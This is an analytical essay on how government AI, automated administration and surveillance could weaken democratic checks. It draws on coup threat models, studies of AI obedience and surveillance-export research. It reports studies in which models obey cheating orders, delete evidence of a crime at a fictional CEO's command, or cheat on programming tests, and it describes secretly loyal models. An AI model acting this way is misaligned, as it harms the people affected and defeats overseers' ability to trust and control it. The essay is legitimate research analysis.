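In Peterson's model, a government that adopts AI weighs faster and cheaper administration against the running costs and the harm a future autocrat might do. The third proposition is that stronger pressure to modernise leads even this careful government to accept more risk. For example, a backlog of benefit claims makes each automated decision more valuable, so the government expands AI review. This requires more codification, and if safeguards stay the same, the risk may exceed what the government would have accepted under less pressure.

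The proposition depends on safeguards staying the same. Peterson expects this because software can bring savings quickly, while safeguards often need new laws, independent staff and money, and governments tend to create them only after a scandal. This is plausible, but a government could refuse to expand a system until its safeguards were ready. The model assumes the delay and does not explain why some governments would avoid it.

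Suppose the backlog clears and a later democratic government wants to reduce the risk. It has inherited the large system with weaker safeguards, in which *s* is 0.9 and within-form erosion has a 54 per cent chance of success. To lower that chance to 40 per cent, it would have to cut insider-facing standardisation to about 0.58. Each cut means redesigning routines that several offices depend on. If the government stops at 0.7 because the next cut doesn't seem worth the effort, the chance of success falls only to 46 per cent.

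Peterson shows that this kind of partial repair can be a rational choice, and that it becomes more likely as the installed system grows. The model includes only one round of repair, so it can explain a risk that lasts past the next election but is of little use for judging one that lasts for decades. Later governments might each remove a little more of the system, or add to it during crises of their own.

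### How much depends on the assumptions

Peterson does not test any of this on data. The first proposition follows almost directly from Peterson's assumption that each attempt is at least as likely to succeed when codification is higher. An appendix shows that the general direction of the results holds under other formulas, but the size of the risk can change a great deal. For example, the main formula assumes that one successful action is enough to cause democratic failure. If failure requires two, the risk from within-form erosion falls from 16 to about 1 per cent in the small system and from 54 to 18 per cent in the large one.

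A more fundamental objection is that codification may shrink the grey zone by settling what the law means, which would leave insiders fewer contested cases to exploit. Peterson accepts this possibility in an appendix and multiplies the *η* × *x* × *s* term by the share of contested cases that remain open. If the share of cases settled rose steadily with codification, reaching nine in ten at full codification, *F* in the large system with weaker safeguards would fall throughout, from 52 to 14 per cent, and the reversal would disappear. If full codification settled only half of them, *F* would fall to about 37 per cent and then stay nearly flat.

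Which case is more realistic depends on the kind of rule. Afane and colleagues describe a worker who quit after an employer cut his pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Colorado's guidance requires an official to establish whether the worker objected and whether the cut was unreasonable. A checklist can ensure that someone asks about the objection, which is a matter of fact, but it cannot settle whether the cut was unreasonable, because that depends on the employer's finances, the local economy and what similar workers accepted.

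An AI model may still give a consistent answer to such a question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises judges who ask a model for the ordinary meaning of a disputed word, because this presumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. For example, courts may disagree about whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule banning vehicles from a park. If an agency's software always answers yes, the approval line is clear but the legal dispute remains unresolved. Peterson's argument is strongest in these cases, and many of the powers an autocrat would want, such as those over public order or national security, depend on similarly vague words.

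Too little codification may create a different opportunity for abuse. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models and phrased each question in nine ways. In all but 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one phrasing changed the model's answer. They warn that people with a stake in the outcome could keep rephrasing the question until they get the answer they want. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so current models' answers probably vary less. But if the problem persists at all, standardizing the wording of questions removes that opportunity, and the first steps of codification may protect against abuse more than Peterson's formula implies.

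Human officials can also be corrupt or obedient. Peterson acknowledges this, but the main formula keeps the baseline *μ*0 constant however much work AI takes over. Suppose instead that *μ*0 is 0.6 when people do all the work, because an autocrat can easily find officials to cooperate, and that it falls proportionally as AI replaces them. With *η* at 1, the risk from within-form erosion is 45 per cent without AI, 42 per cent in the small system and 57 per cent in the large one, so a modest amount of AI would make the country slightly safer.

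A government can also weaken resistance among its staff without AI. Caputo notes that a 2026 US rule created a class of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will. A fair assessment of AI review has to compare it with the civil service a successor would otherwise control, which may be less independent by then than it was when the government adopted the software.

### Where accountability is weakest

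Within-form erosion matters most when overt abuse is likely to fail. If overt abuse succeeds one time in ten, moving from the small system to the large one, both with *η* at 1, raises the total risk of failure from 24 to 58 per cent. If overt abuse succeeds nine times in ten, the same change raises the risk only from 92 to 95 per cent. A ruler whom no court can stop has little need to find a version of a proposal that will pass review. Law and Justice, for example, kept judges off the Constitutional Tribunal, so it did not need a legal way around them.

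Weak accountability also makes *η* larger, because harmful decisions stay in force longer when nobody can reverse them. Some rulers who could break the law openly still prefer to look lawful to voters, lenders or foreign governments. Peterson's argument therefore fits Belarus less well than it fits countries such as the United States in 2025, where courts and legislatures are weaker than they were but still have some power.

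Peterson expects the danger to be greatest where AI decides or controls important approvals, where officials get quick and informative feedback, where many offices reuse the same criteria, and where the people who test a proposal can also put it into effect. Peterson expects less danger where AI only advises, where few people can see the results of internal tests, or where an independent body conducts the review.

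### What evidence would support the argument

Peterson predicts that, after a change of government, actions that pass formal review but attract public challenge will become more common where AI review is broad, stable and widely reused. The increase should be largest where insiders can revise proposals quickly and smallest where AI only advises. Peterson also predicts that governments will only partly reverse expansions made during a crisis, keeping the audit records but removing only some of the standardisation, especially where the installed system is large. If researchers could see internal records, Peterson expects they would find that proposals were revised repeatedly before approval.

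Partial reversal would be weak evidence of abuse on its own, because governments keep parts of old computer systems for many reasons, including cost and habit. A rise in contested approvals could also mislead, because better records give journalists and opponents more to find.

A better test would compare agencies under the same government, before and after a turnover, by how much they had relied on AI review beforehand. It would also have to show that the increase came from actions that passed AI review, because a new government may be more aggressive in some policy areas regardless of the software. Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. The inventory could help researchers choose agencies to compare, but it counts uses rather than decisions, so a tool that a few analysts consult would count the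 same as one that screens every application for a benefit.

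## Could AI free a government from officials who can refuse orders?

In Peterson's model, officials submit proposals and software checks them. If software also did the officials' work, a ruler would no longer have to persuade them, and there would be no one in those jobs to refuse orders.

### Why rulers need other people

No ruler can collect taxes, guard prisons or count ballots alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, clerks and workers. This dependence spreads power through a society, because any of these people can refuse to help.

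Officials can refuse orders quietly. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor formerly of the US Department of Justice, describes career officials who slow an order down, misinterpret it or never find out what the president wants. He recalls President Truman's prediction that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

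Open refusal can matter even when it fails to stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals turned the order into a public scandal, and Nixon left office within ten months.

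*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons why American officials might resist illegal orders. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, they have their own moral and political commitments, and a later president may prosecute them. The last reason depends on turnover. An official who expects the opposition to govern in three years may hesitate to follow an illegal order, even if the courts are reluctant to challenge the government today. Software has no career or liberty to lose, so the threat of prosecution would not deter it.

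Human refusal is also unreliable. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the experiment in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram told 40 men to give another person electric shocks of up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the men did not know that. Twenty-six of them continued to the highest voltage.

### How automation lowers the number of people a ruler needs

The mechanism has three steps:

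1. A government gives AI tasks that officials used to do, usually for ordinary reasons such as cost.
2. The AI takes its instructions from one person or office, whereas officials also answered to the law, their profession and their conscience.
3. Fewer people therefore have to agree before an order takes effect.

Consider an example with invented numbers. An improper order needs the help of 20 officials, each of whom has a one in ten chance of refusing or leaking, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The government then gives 18 of the 20 jobs to copies of one AI model, which all respond to the order in the same way.

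| Who does the 20 jobs | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 people | 12% |
| 2 people and AI that always obeys | 81% |
| 2 people and AI that refuses one time in ten | 73% |
| 2 people and AI that refuses nine times in ten | 8% |
| The same, but the ruler can try ten wordings of the order | 53% |

An AI model that is as likely to refuse an order as the average official is a much weaker check than the officials it replaces, because 18 separate chances of refusal become one. But a model that nearly always refuses is a stronger check than all the human staff together. The last row assumes that each rewording of an order gives the ruler a new one in ten chance of success. A minister who tried ten wordings on a human official would create a witness, whereas software may keep no memory of earlier attempts.

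The table exaggerates the human check because officials watch each other and tend to comply or resist together. It also leaves out the ruler's power to choose who stays. Rozenshtein reports that in Project Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to analyse video, 20 people now do work that once required 2,000. If one analyst in fifty would help to spy on the opposition, a ruler would have to search among 100,000 analysts to find 2,000 willing ones, but among only 1,000 to find 20. AI can therefore remove the check without replacing everyone, as long as it reduces the number of posts below the number of people who would do the work willingly.

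### The three risks in *AI-Enabled Coups*

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They wrote in April 2025 that such AI would have to be far more capable than the systems of the time, but could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They identify three ways it would help a small group seize a state.

The first is *singular loyalty*, where an institution's AI puts its leader's orders ahead of anyone else's. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive with only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the change and the president replaces the staff. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, since any leader would like subordinates who follow orders.

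Good intentions may not prevent this either, because it is hard to specify when an AI system should disobey. If its designers tell it to follow both the law and the president, they still have to decide what it does when the president and the courts disagree about the law. To stop a coup, a military system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that an order was legal. Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be reluctant to trust software with that judgment.

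An AI has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. The head of an AI company could order its internal systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to later ones, and eventually governments and armies would be using models that had it. Davidson and colleagues say that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to secretly give a prominent model such a loyalty. They expect it to become easier as AI takes over AI research and fewer people watch how companies build their models.

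The remaining risk is *exclusive access*, in which a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's, perhaps to plan a campaign against the courts or break into military computers. This could happen even if governments and armies had automated very little. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as development costs rise and governments centralise projects for security. But they also give evidence against this. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have since, and some cheaper models have performed nearly as well as the best ones.

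Singular loyalty is the most relevant of these risks for most countries with frequent turnover and weak accountability. Few of them develop leading AI models, so their politicians are unlikely to have exclusive access to such models or the means to hide a loyalty inside one. But any government that buys a model can write the standing instructions that determine whose orders it follows.

### Sudden seizure and gradual erosion

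A coup needs armed force, but often not much. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene. Davidson and colleagues conclude that AI could make a coup possible long before it ran a whole army. A leader would need to control a few automated units and keep the rest of the army from interfering.

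Gradual erosion, including the within-form kind that Peterson describes, needs no armed force. An elected leader might send tax inspectors to opposition newspapers or change how judges are appointed. These steps take lawyers, inspectors and clerks, and AI can already do much of their paperwork. Automation is therefore likely to make erosion easier before it makes coups easier.

However, human refusal may be a weaker check on erosion than on a coup. A soldier ordered to surround parliament knows what he is joining, but a clerk who processes one more newspaper audit may not, and each step may be legal. Replacing clerks with AI would therefore remove less protection than replacing soldiers, whose loyalty to democratic institutions Davidson and colleagues credit for the rarity of coups in mature democracies.

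A successful coup ends turnover at once, whereas erosion leaves elections in place for some time, so voters can still remove the government and a successor can repair the damage. Davidson and colleagues also describe a slower danger, in which a state comes to draw most of its revenue from taxing AI companies. Its rulers would then depend less on citizens' work and have less reason to keep them prosperous, as has often happened in countries that depend on oil revenue.

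### The American presidency

Rozenshtein applies a similar argument to a government that stays within existing law. He describes five mechanisms through which AI could concentrate power in the White House, and says all are possible with current tools or will be within a few years. Not all of them make officials less necessary.

| Mechanism | How AI would increase presidential power | Effect on the need for officials |
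|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Frequent AI-driven attacks justify emergency measures that never lapse | Little |
| Perfect enforcement | Software detects every violation, such as every overstayed visa | Officers no longer choose cases but still make arrests |
| Information dominance | The government floods public debate with messages tailored to each reader | Fewer writers and press officers |
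| National security secrecy | AI that nobody can explain acts within seconds, behind classification | Officers learn of an operation after it has ended |
| Central control | A model of the president's preferences checks memos and decisions in every agency | Fewer officials exercise judgment |

The first four increase what a president can do, while the fifth determines how closely the president can control it. Lawyers have long argued over whether the American constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch. Rozenshtein thinks the argument mattered less than it seemed to, because nobody could supervise nearly three million employees. A model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts could supervise them, and even produce a presidential opinion on wetlands permits or organic food labels, which no president has time to consider.

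Rozenshtein's main real example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that the new administration had set up, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them paid resignation. It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. He infers that the same technology could search all official messages for dissent. The government would still need its officials, but easier surveillance could have a similar effect to replacing them, because people who know that software scans their messages will be slower to leak or organise a refusal.

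In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) replies to Rozenshtein that he expects more power to come from information flowing up to one model in the Oval Office than from presidential preferences flowing down to every official. In his design, separate AI agents for areas such as defence, finance and diplomacy would each draw on government data, and the president would consult them all through a single interface. He regards this as inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use such tools.

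Under DiNapoli's version, officials would no longer be protected by the president's ignorance, but people would still carry out the orders and could still refuse them. They could also mislead the model by changing what they enter in their files. DiNapoli finds few legal limits on such a system. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. Constitutional protections against unreasonable searches would apply, a records law might require the White House to keep the president's questions and the model's answers, and Congress could attach conditions to the funding. It is unclear whether a president may defer to a machine on decisions the constitution assigns to the president personally.

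O'Keefe and colleagues describe four consequences of replacing officials with AI agents. The agents would be less likely to resist unlawful orders. They would not leak, because the government would design them to protect secrets, whereas conscientious staff exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. They could act before a court had time to intervene. They could also act online without revealing that they worked for the state, so the victim of a hack might never learn whom to sue.

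Leaks are the hardest of these to replace, because a source inside a ministry can talk to a journalist without waiting for an election. AI agents can keep far more complete records than officials do, but a successor could read them only after taking office, and only if the outgoing government had not deleted them.

These arguments apply best to presidential systems. In a coalition government, each party usually controls its own ministries, so a prime minister who wanted to put all of the state's AI under one office would have to take control from the other parties, which would have good reason to object. Many countries with frequent turnover have coalition governments.

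### Do AI systems refuse improper orders?

All this assumes that AI obeys improper orders more readily than people do. Nils Köbis and colleagues published the best direct comparison, 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the main results.

In the basic task, participants rolled a die and earned more money for reporting a higher number. When they reported it themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When they told a machine which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent were honest. When they only set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, no more than 16 per cent were. People were more willing to cheat when a machine did it for them, especially when they did not have to tell it exactly what to report.

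Köbis and colleagues then tested whether people and the AI model GPT-4 would carry out dishonest instructions written by participants. The human agents could earn a bonus by doing what the writer intended. Nearly all agents of both kinds followed honest instructions. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, 42 per cent of people complied in the die task, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. Three other models also complied more often than people did. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's instructions, which is of little use if the user wants to cheat.

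The stakes in these studies were small and the models are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between people and AI with 2026 models, but newer experiments test AI alone on more serious requests. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they were monitoring staff messages at a bank and should obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to see the chief executive in the basement, and then written that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told the AI that he had dealt with the employee permanently and ordered it to delete the man's messages.

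Each model faced this scenario ten times. Twelve of the 16 deleted evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. The other four never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always obeyed, while its later GPT-5.2 always refused and tried to get help for the employee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had followed instructions to cheat more often than people did in the work of Köbis and colleagues, refused in all ten runs. Obedience therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on what the order would do, so a government that wanted obedient AI could look for a model that obeys. Rivasseau tested only one scenario, with no human comparison, and some models may have identified it as a possible test.

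In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests for power, none of which mentioned an improper method. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests that would give the user power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of those that would make someone else lose power, and 23.6 per cent of those that would transfer power from someone else to the user. For transfers, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when one person would lose power to 41.3 per cent when a whole society would.

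The models distinguished between taking a rival's job and taking power from a country, but on average they still helped with more than half of the largest power grabs. Some of these requests could describe ordinary politics, so refusing was not always the right answer. Martorell and colleagues also asked the models for advice rather than ordering them to act, and switched off their step-by-step reasoning. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is mildly reassuring about a chain of command in which AI agents instruct each other.

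A government would also write its own standing instructions for the models it uses. *AuAu* (2026), which tests models for authoritarian tendencies, found that a simple authoritarian instruction greatly strengthened those tendencies in 15 of 17 models. Tests with neutral instructions, such as those in *PowerBench*, may therefore overstate how often the same models would refuse a government that had instructed them to obey.

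A model's answers to moral questions also don't reliably predict what it will do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three recent models rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. No one had ordered the cheating, so this is evidence about whether models act as they say they would, rather than whether they obey orders. But an agency that checked a model only by asking what it would do could badly misjudge it.

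### What present systems can replace

Obedient software is of limited use to a ruler if it cannot do officials' work. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the US executive branch works, and that governments adopt software slowly. But current AI systems are good at reading, sorting, comparing and drafting, so a security service that once needed hundreds of people to read intercepted messages may now need only a few to check what a model has flagged.

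Physical work is much harder to automate. Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at every task. If a government wants to silence an opposition leader, AI can search her tax records, find an irregularity and draft the charge. It can also file the case if the courts accept electronic filings. But police officers still have to arrest her, guards have to hold her, and technicians have to keep the computers running. Any of them can refuse, although they have less reason to if nobody in the tax office has told them that the charge is a pretext.

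The current danger is therefore greatest where a state can harm someone through records alone, by stopping a pension, freezing an account or cancelling a licence. These actions require fewer people, and those who take part may see only the last step.

### The case for an obedient administration

Unelected officials can also do harm by quietly blocking the changes that voters elected a new government to make. The election then has little effect, and when a policy fails, voters cannot tell whether to blame the minister or the ministry, which makes it harder to hold either to account. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president carry out the programme that voters chose has significant benefits, and they disagree among themselves about how far AI should go in government.

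The US Supreme Court has reasoned that the president should oversee the executive because the whole nation elects the president. Rozenshtein considers this a poor argument, but observes that if it were right, software that applied the president's preferences to every decision would be the most democratic way to run the executive. The argument is weak partly because voters also elect the legislature that wrote the laws, and partly because nobody voted for the opinion a model infers the president would hold on a subject such as organic food labels.

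The case for AI that obeys orders is stronger in countries where governments change often and each one gives public jobs to its supporters. A minister who fills the civil service with loyalists in his last month relies on their power to refuse his successor's orders. If the successor can give their work to AI, the loyalists can no longer obstruct it, and this old method of entrenchment stops working. Inside a ministry, officials who defend the law can be hard to tell from those who defend the previous government, because both delay orders and leak to the press. An AI system that refused only unlawful orders would defend the law without protecting the previous government, if its designers could determine what the law requires.

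The risk depends on whether the AI obeys whoever holds an office or a particular person. If it obeys the officeholder, a new government gains control of an obedient administration on its first day and can cancel its predecessor's policies faster than a human civil service would allow. This works against lock-in but makes misuse by a successor easier. If the AI obeys a particular person, an outgoing leader could keep control of it after losing an election. The two cases are hard to tell apart when an election result is disputed and no court has the authority to settle it. Software will then obey whoever holds the passwords, whereas human officials can each decide whom to recognise as the government.

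## Does surveillance AI help rulers stay in power where accountability is weak?

Citizens, like officials, can obstruct a ruler. They can march, join the opposition and vote, but surveillance may discourage them. Police have long been able to film a crowd, but they could rarely identify more than a few people in it. Facial-recognition software can identify thousands from one recording, so someone who fears for her job may stay away from a protest even if no officer would have stopped her.

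### Unrest and police purchases in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of whether surveillance AI helps rulers stay in power. It examines China, where the Communist Party has governed since 1949 and faces unrest but no election it could lose. The economist Avi Goldfarb called the research pioneering in an interview for *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023).

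The study uses GDELT, a database of events extracted from the world's news reports, to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. It combines these with almost three million government contracts from the finance ministry's database and with company records, which identify 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with these firms. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

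Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures (usually a city and its surroundings) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), its security agencies signed 0.2 standard deviations more AI contracts in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

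This could still be a coincidence. A booming city may have both more land disputes and more money for police software. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether protests lead cities to buy the technology. Suppose people are protesting across China, but a thunderstorm keeps them indoors in one city while they march under clear skies in another. The storm has nothing to do with either city's budget, so if the second city then buys more facial recognition, the march is the likely reason.

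A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations, and whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. Weather alone predicted little. When the researchers used only the unrest that these factors predicted, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. However, the procedure involves some random sampling, and the median estimate over 100 repetitions was 0.24. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

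Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of the new posts to desk staff. This is evidence that AI can reduce the number of people a ruler needs, though it covers only recruitment.

### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already owned more AI. They used weather because the places with the most protests buy the most AI, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. They found that one standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. For example, if good protest weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, a prefecture with that much more AI would have about six extra.

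Although the weather is random, prefectures choose how much AI to buy, and those that buy a lot may also recruit informers or threaten organisers, which could explain the result. Beraja and colleagues also looked at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies. Its estimated effect was about a fifth as large and could easily be zero, so a general enthusiasm for technology is an unlikely explanation. Past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' career prospects did not explain the result either. These checks cannot rule out every other method of repression, and the result is only weakly significant in two of the four versions of the main estimate.

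AI and cameras together appeared to reduce the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by more than half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. But in the same estimate, larger stocks of both were associated with more unrest in average weather, and with less only when the weather strongly favoured protest. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI helps police contain surges of protest better than the claim that it reduces a city's unrest overall.

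None of these results shows that the party would have lost power without AI. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

### How repression improved the technology

Beraja and colleagues also followed firms that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture with above-average recent unrest. Within two years, these firms had released about ten more software products (49 per cent more) than they otherwise would have, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Their chance of starting to export rose by three to four percentage points, from a very low base.

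Police contracts give firms money and access to government data, such as street video, that they can use to train their software. This may create a loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the software, and better software makes later unrest easier to control. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other AI firms suffered. But they counted software releases, most of which they describe as small inventions rather than breakthroughs, so the loop may be slow.

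### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues next studied where this technology goes. The April 2025 version of their paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

They divided importing countries by Polity score, which runs from −10 for a full autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. In the tables, countries that score below 7 count as "autocracies and weak democracies", although the text at one point gives the cutoff as 6. This group includes both monarchies that hold no national elections and countries where governments regularly lose them.

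Mature democracies signed more deals, averaging 18.2 per country compared with 8.5 in less democratic countries. They are richer and buy more technology of every kind. But surveillance AI makes up a larger share of less democratic countries' advanced technology imports, and these countries tend to buy from China. Compared with China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots, Chinese surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to a less democratic country than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such pattern.

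The timing of purchases is better evidence of what the buyers wanted. In the less democratic group, one standard deviation more unrest made a country seven to ten percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in the same year, though the lower estimate is only weakly significant. Purchases did not rise in earlier or later years, and mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way. Arms imports from China followed the same pattern as surveillance AI, but imports of other advanced technologies did not. Governments that buy both weapons and facial recognition during protests probably want them for controlling unrest rather than for civilian uses such as traffic management.

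### Declining institutions

Beraja and colleagues also compared these purchases with the quality of elections in 46 of the less democratic countries. They used an index that covers, among other things, whether opposition parties can run without harassment and whether the media are biased. Between the mid-2000s and the end of the 2010s, election quality declined more in countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in imports was associated with a fall of 0.56 points, nearly as large as the typical difference between countries in the group.

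This does not show that the imports caused the decline. A president who decides to stay in office by any means may buy cameras, arrest opponents and take over television stations in the same year. That decision would then explain both the cameras and the worse elections, and the elections might have deteriorated just as much without the cameras. The decline could also have led to the imports, because a rigged election can bring people onto the streets and lead the police to buy equipment. The comparison covers more than a decade, so it cannot show whether a country's decline began before or after its purchases.

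The size of the association is another reason for doubt. The average country in this group signed about two deals with Chinese firms in 14 years, and it would be surprising if so few contracts did so much damage to its elections. Imports from the United States during unrest were also associated with decline, although that estimate is less precise, so the pattern does not seem specific to Chinese products. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline both result from a government's effort to gain more control.

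One of their comparisons bears more directly on lock-in. Among countries that imported more than the median amount of AI during high unrest, 1 of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 others. If imports made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this unusual nearly one time in five.

### Six systems in use

It is hard to tell from national averages how a particular system escapes control. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government and police systems from conception to current use.

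| System | Place | Use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Cameras that read number plates | Expanding |
| Live facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in crowds | Expanding |
| Slimme Check | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommending military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Monitoring residents, especially Uyghurs | Expanding |
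| Sfera | Moscow | Facial recognition on the metro | Expanding |

Sfera is the clearest example of a system whose purpose changed. Moscow introduced it as a modern way to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Police also detained former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. Russian law restricts the handling of biometric data but exempts the security services.

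Sania and colleagues found that such systems don't need to be very advanced. The platform in Xinjiang collects data with sophisticated cameras but selects people to detain using simple fixed rules. A government could therefore use this kind of surveillance without access to the best AI models, which matters for poorer countries.

They also found that a system can escape oversight because nobody controls all of it. Flock Safety, a private company, has cameras in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers, who include police departments, shops and residents' associations, own the footage. Police must record a reason for each search, but investigators found entries too vague to audit. Federal agencies have avoided limits in state law and in their own contracts by getting data through informal arrangements with local police and residents. When something goes wrong, the company, the police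 and the camera's owner can each blame the others.

If the committee in the block of flats installs a plate reader at the gate and shares the data with the police, a newly elected committee can remove it, but cameras in neighbouring streets will still record residents' cars. A change of government in one city has the same limited effect. But an executive that wants to misuse such a network has to obtain data from thousands of owners, some of whom may refuse. Sania and colleagues examine the difficulty of ending surveillance locally, but leave features that might restrain abuse for later research. Their claim about fragmented systems also rests largely on this one American case.

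Officials formally dismantled only Amsterdam's system. Developers had tested it in a pilot and published the results, outside experts had audited it for bias, and the city could show that it performed worse than the existing process. The city also owned the software, and the welfare office did not yet depend on it. This case is encouraging, but it is stronger evidence that officials can stop a system early than that they can remove one police have used for years.

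Sania and colleagues studied six cases and chose systems that already had a documented record, so their work cannot show how common abuse is. They also do not measure whether any system helped a ruler stay in office. Measuring that requires looking at rulers who had such tools and then faced an election.

### Incumbents who lost

Uganda and Zambia show that outcomes can differ. Beraja and colleagues cite *Wall Street Journal* reports that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei helped both governments spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, won another term in January 2021 after 35 years in power, but Zambia's president, Edgar Lungu, lost by about 20 percentage points that August and left office.

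Hungary is a harder test because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed for 16 years and held far more control over media and institutions. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 news outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. In 2021 journalists reported that someone had used Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, against Hungarian reporters and critics of the government. A senior Fidesz politician then confirmed that the interior ministry had bought it.

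In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Budapest's annual Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. By most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched anyway that June, and police later said they would not punish participants. Software can identify people in a crowd that large, but the government still had to decide whether to fine that many voters less than a year before an election.

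Fidesz lost that election on 12 April 2026. According to *Breaking the Spell*, a report from the pro-democracy network D-Hub, the opposition party Tisza won 55.3 per cent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 36.7 per cent and 52 seats. Turnout was 79 per cent. Orbán conceded on election night, describing the results as "painful for us" but "clear", according to blue News' *Orban calls Magyar and congratulates him on his election victory* (2026).

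*Breaking the Spell* (2026) attributes Fidesz's election defeat mainly to Tisza's organising. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, visited more than 700 towns and villages, and supporters formed over 2,500 local groups. Surveillance would be expected to deter these activities because they are easy to monitor. Fidesz also used AI-generated propaganda, which D-Hub considers a failure and which Magyar used to mock the government. However, D-Hub is clearly not neutral, and the propaganda may have persuaded some voters even though Fidesz lost.

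Fidesz's defeat in Hungary in 2026 shows that a ruling party can lose despite control of the media and modern surveillance, but it is weaker evidence that these tools don't help. Tisza won by almost 19 percentage points, so a five-point advantage would not have saved Fidesz, though it could decide a closer election. Fidesz had also already won re-election three times, so some combination of popularity, divided opponents and unfair advantages had kept it in power for 16 years.

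Hungary's voting system favours the largest party. It gave Fidesz 68 per cent of the seats for 54 per cent of the vote in 2022, and Tisza 71 per cent of the seats for 55 per cent of the vote in 2026. blue News' *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority* (2026) explains that a two-thirds majority can amend the constitution and replace Orbán's appointees, and that without it the Constitutional Court could have blocked the new government's reforms. The system that had strengthened Fidesz thus gave Tisza the means to undo much of what Fidesz had built. Poland's coalition did not have a two-thirds majority in 2023.

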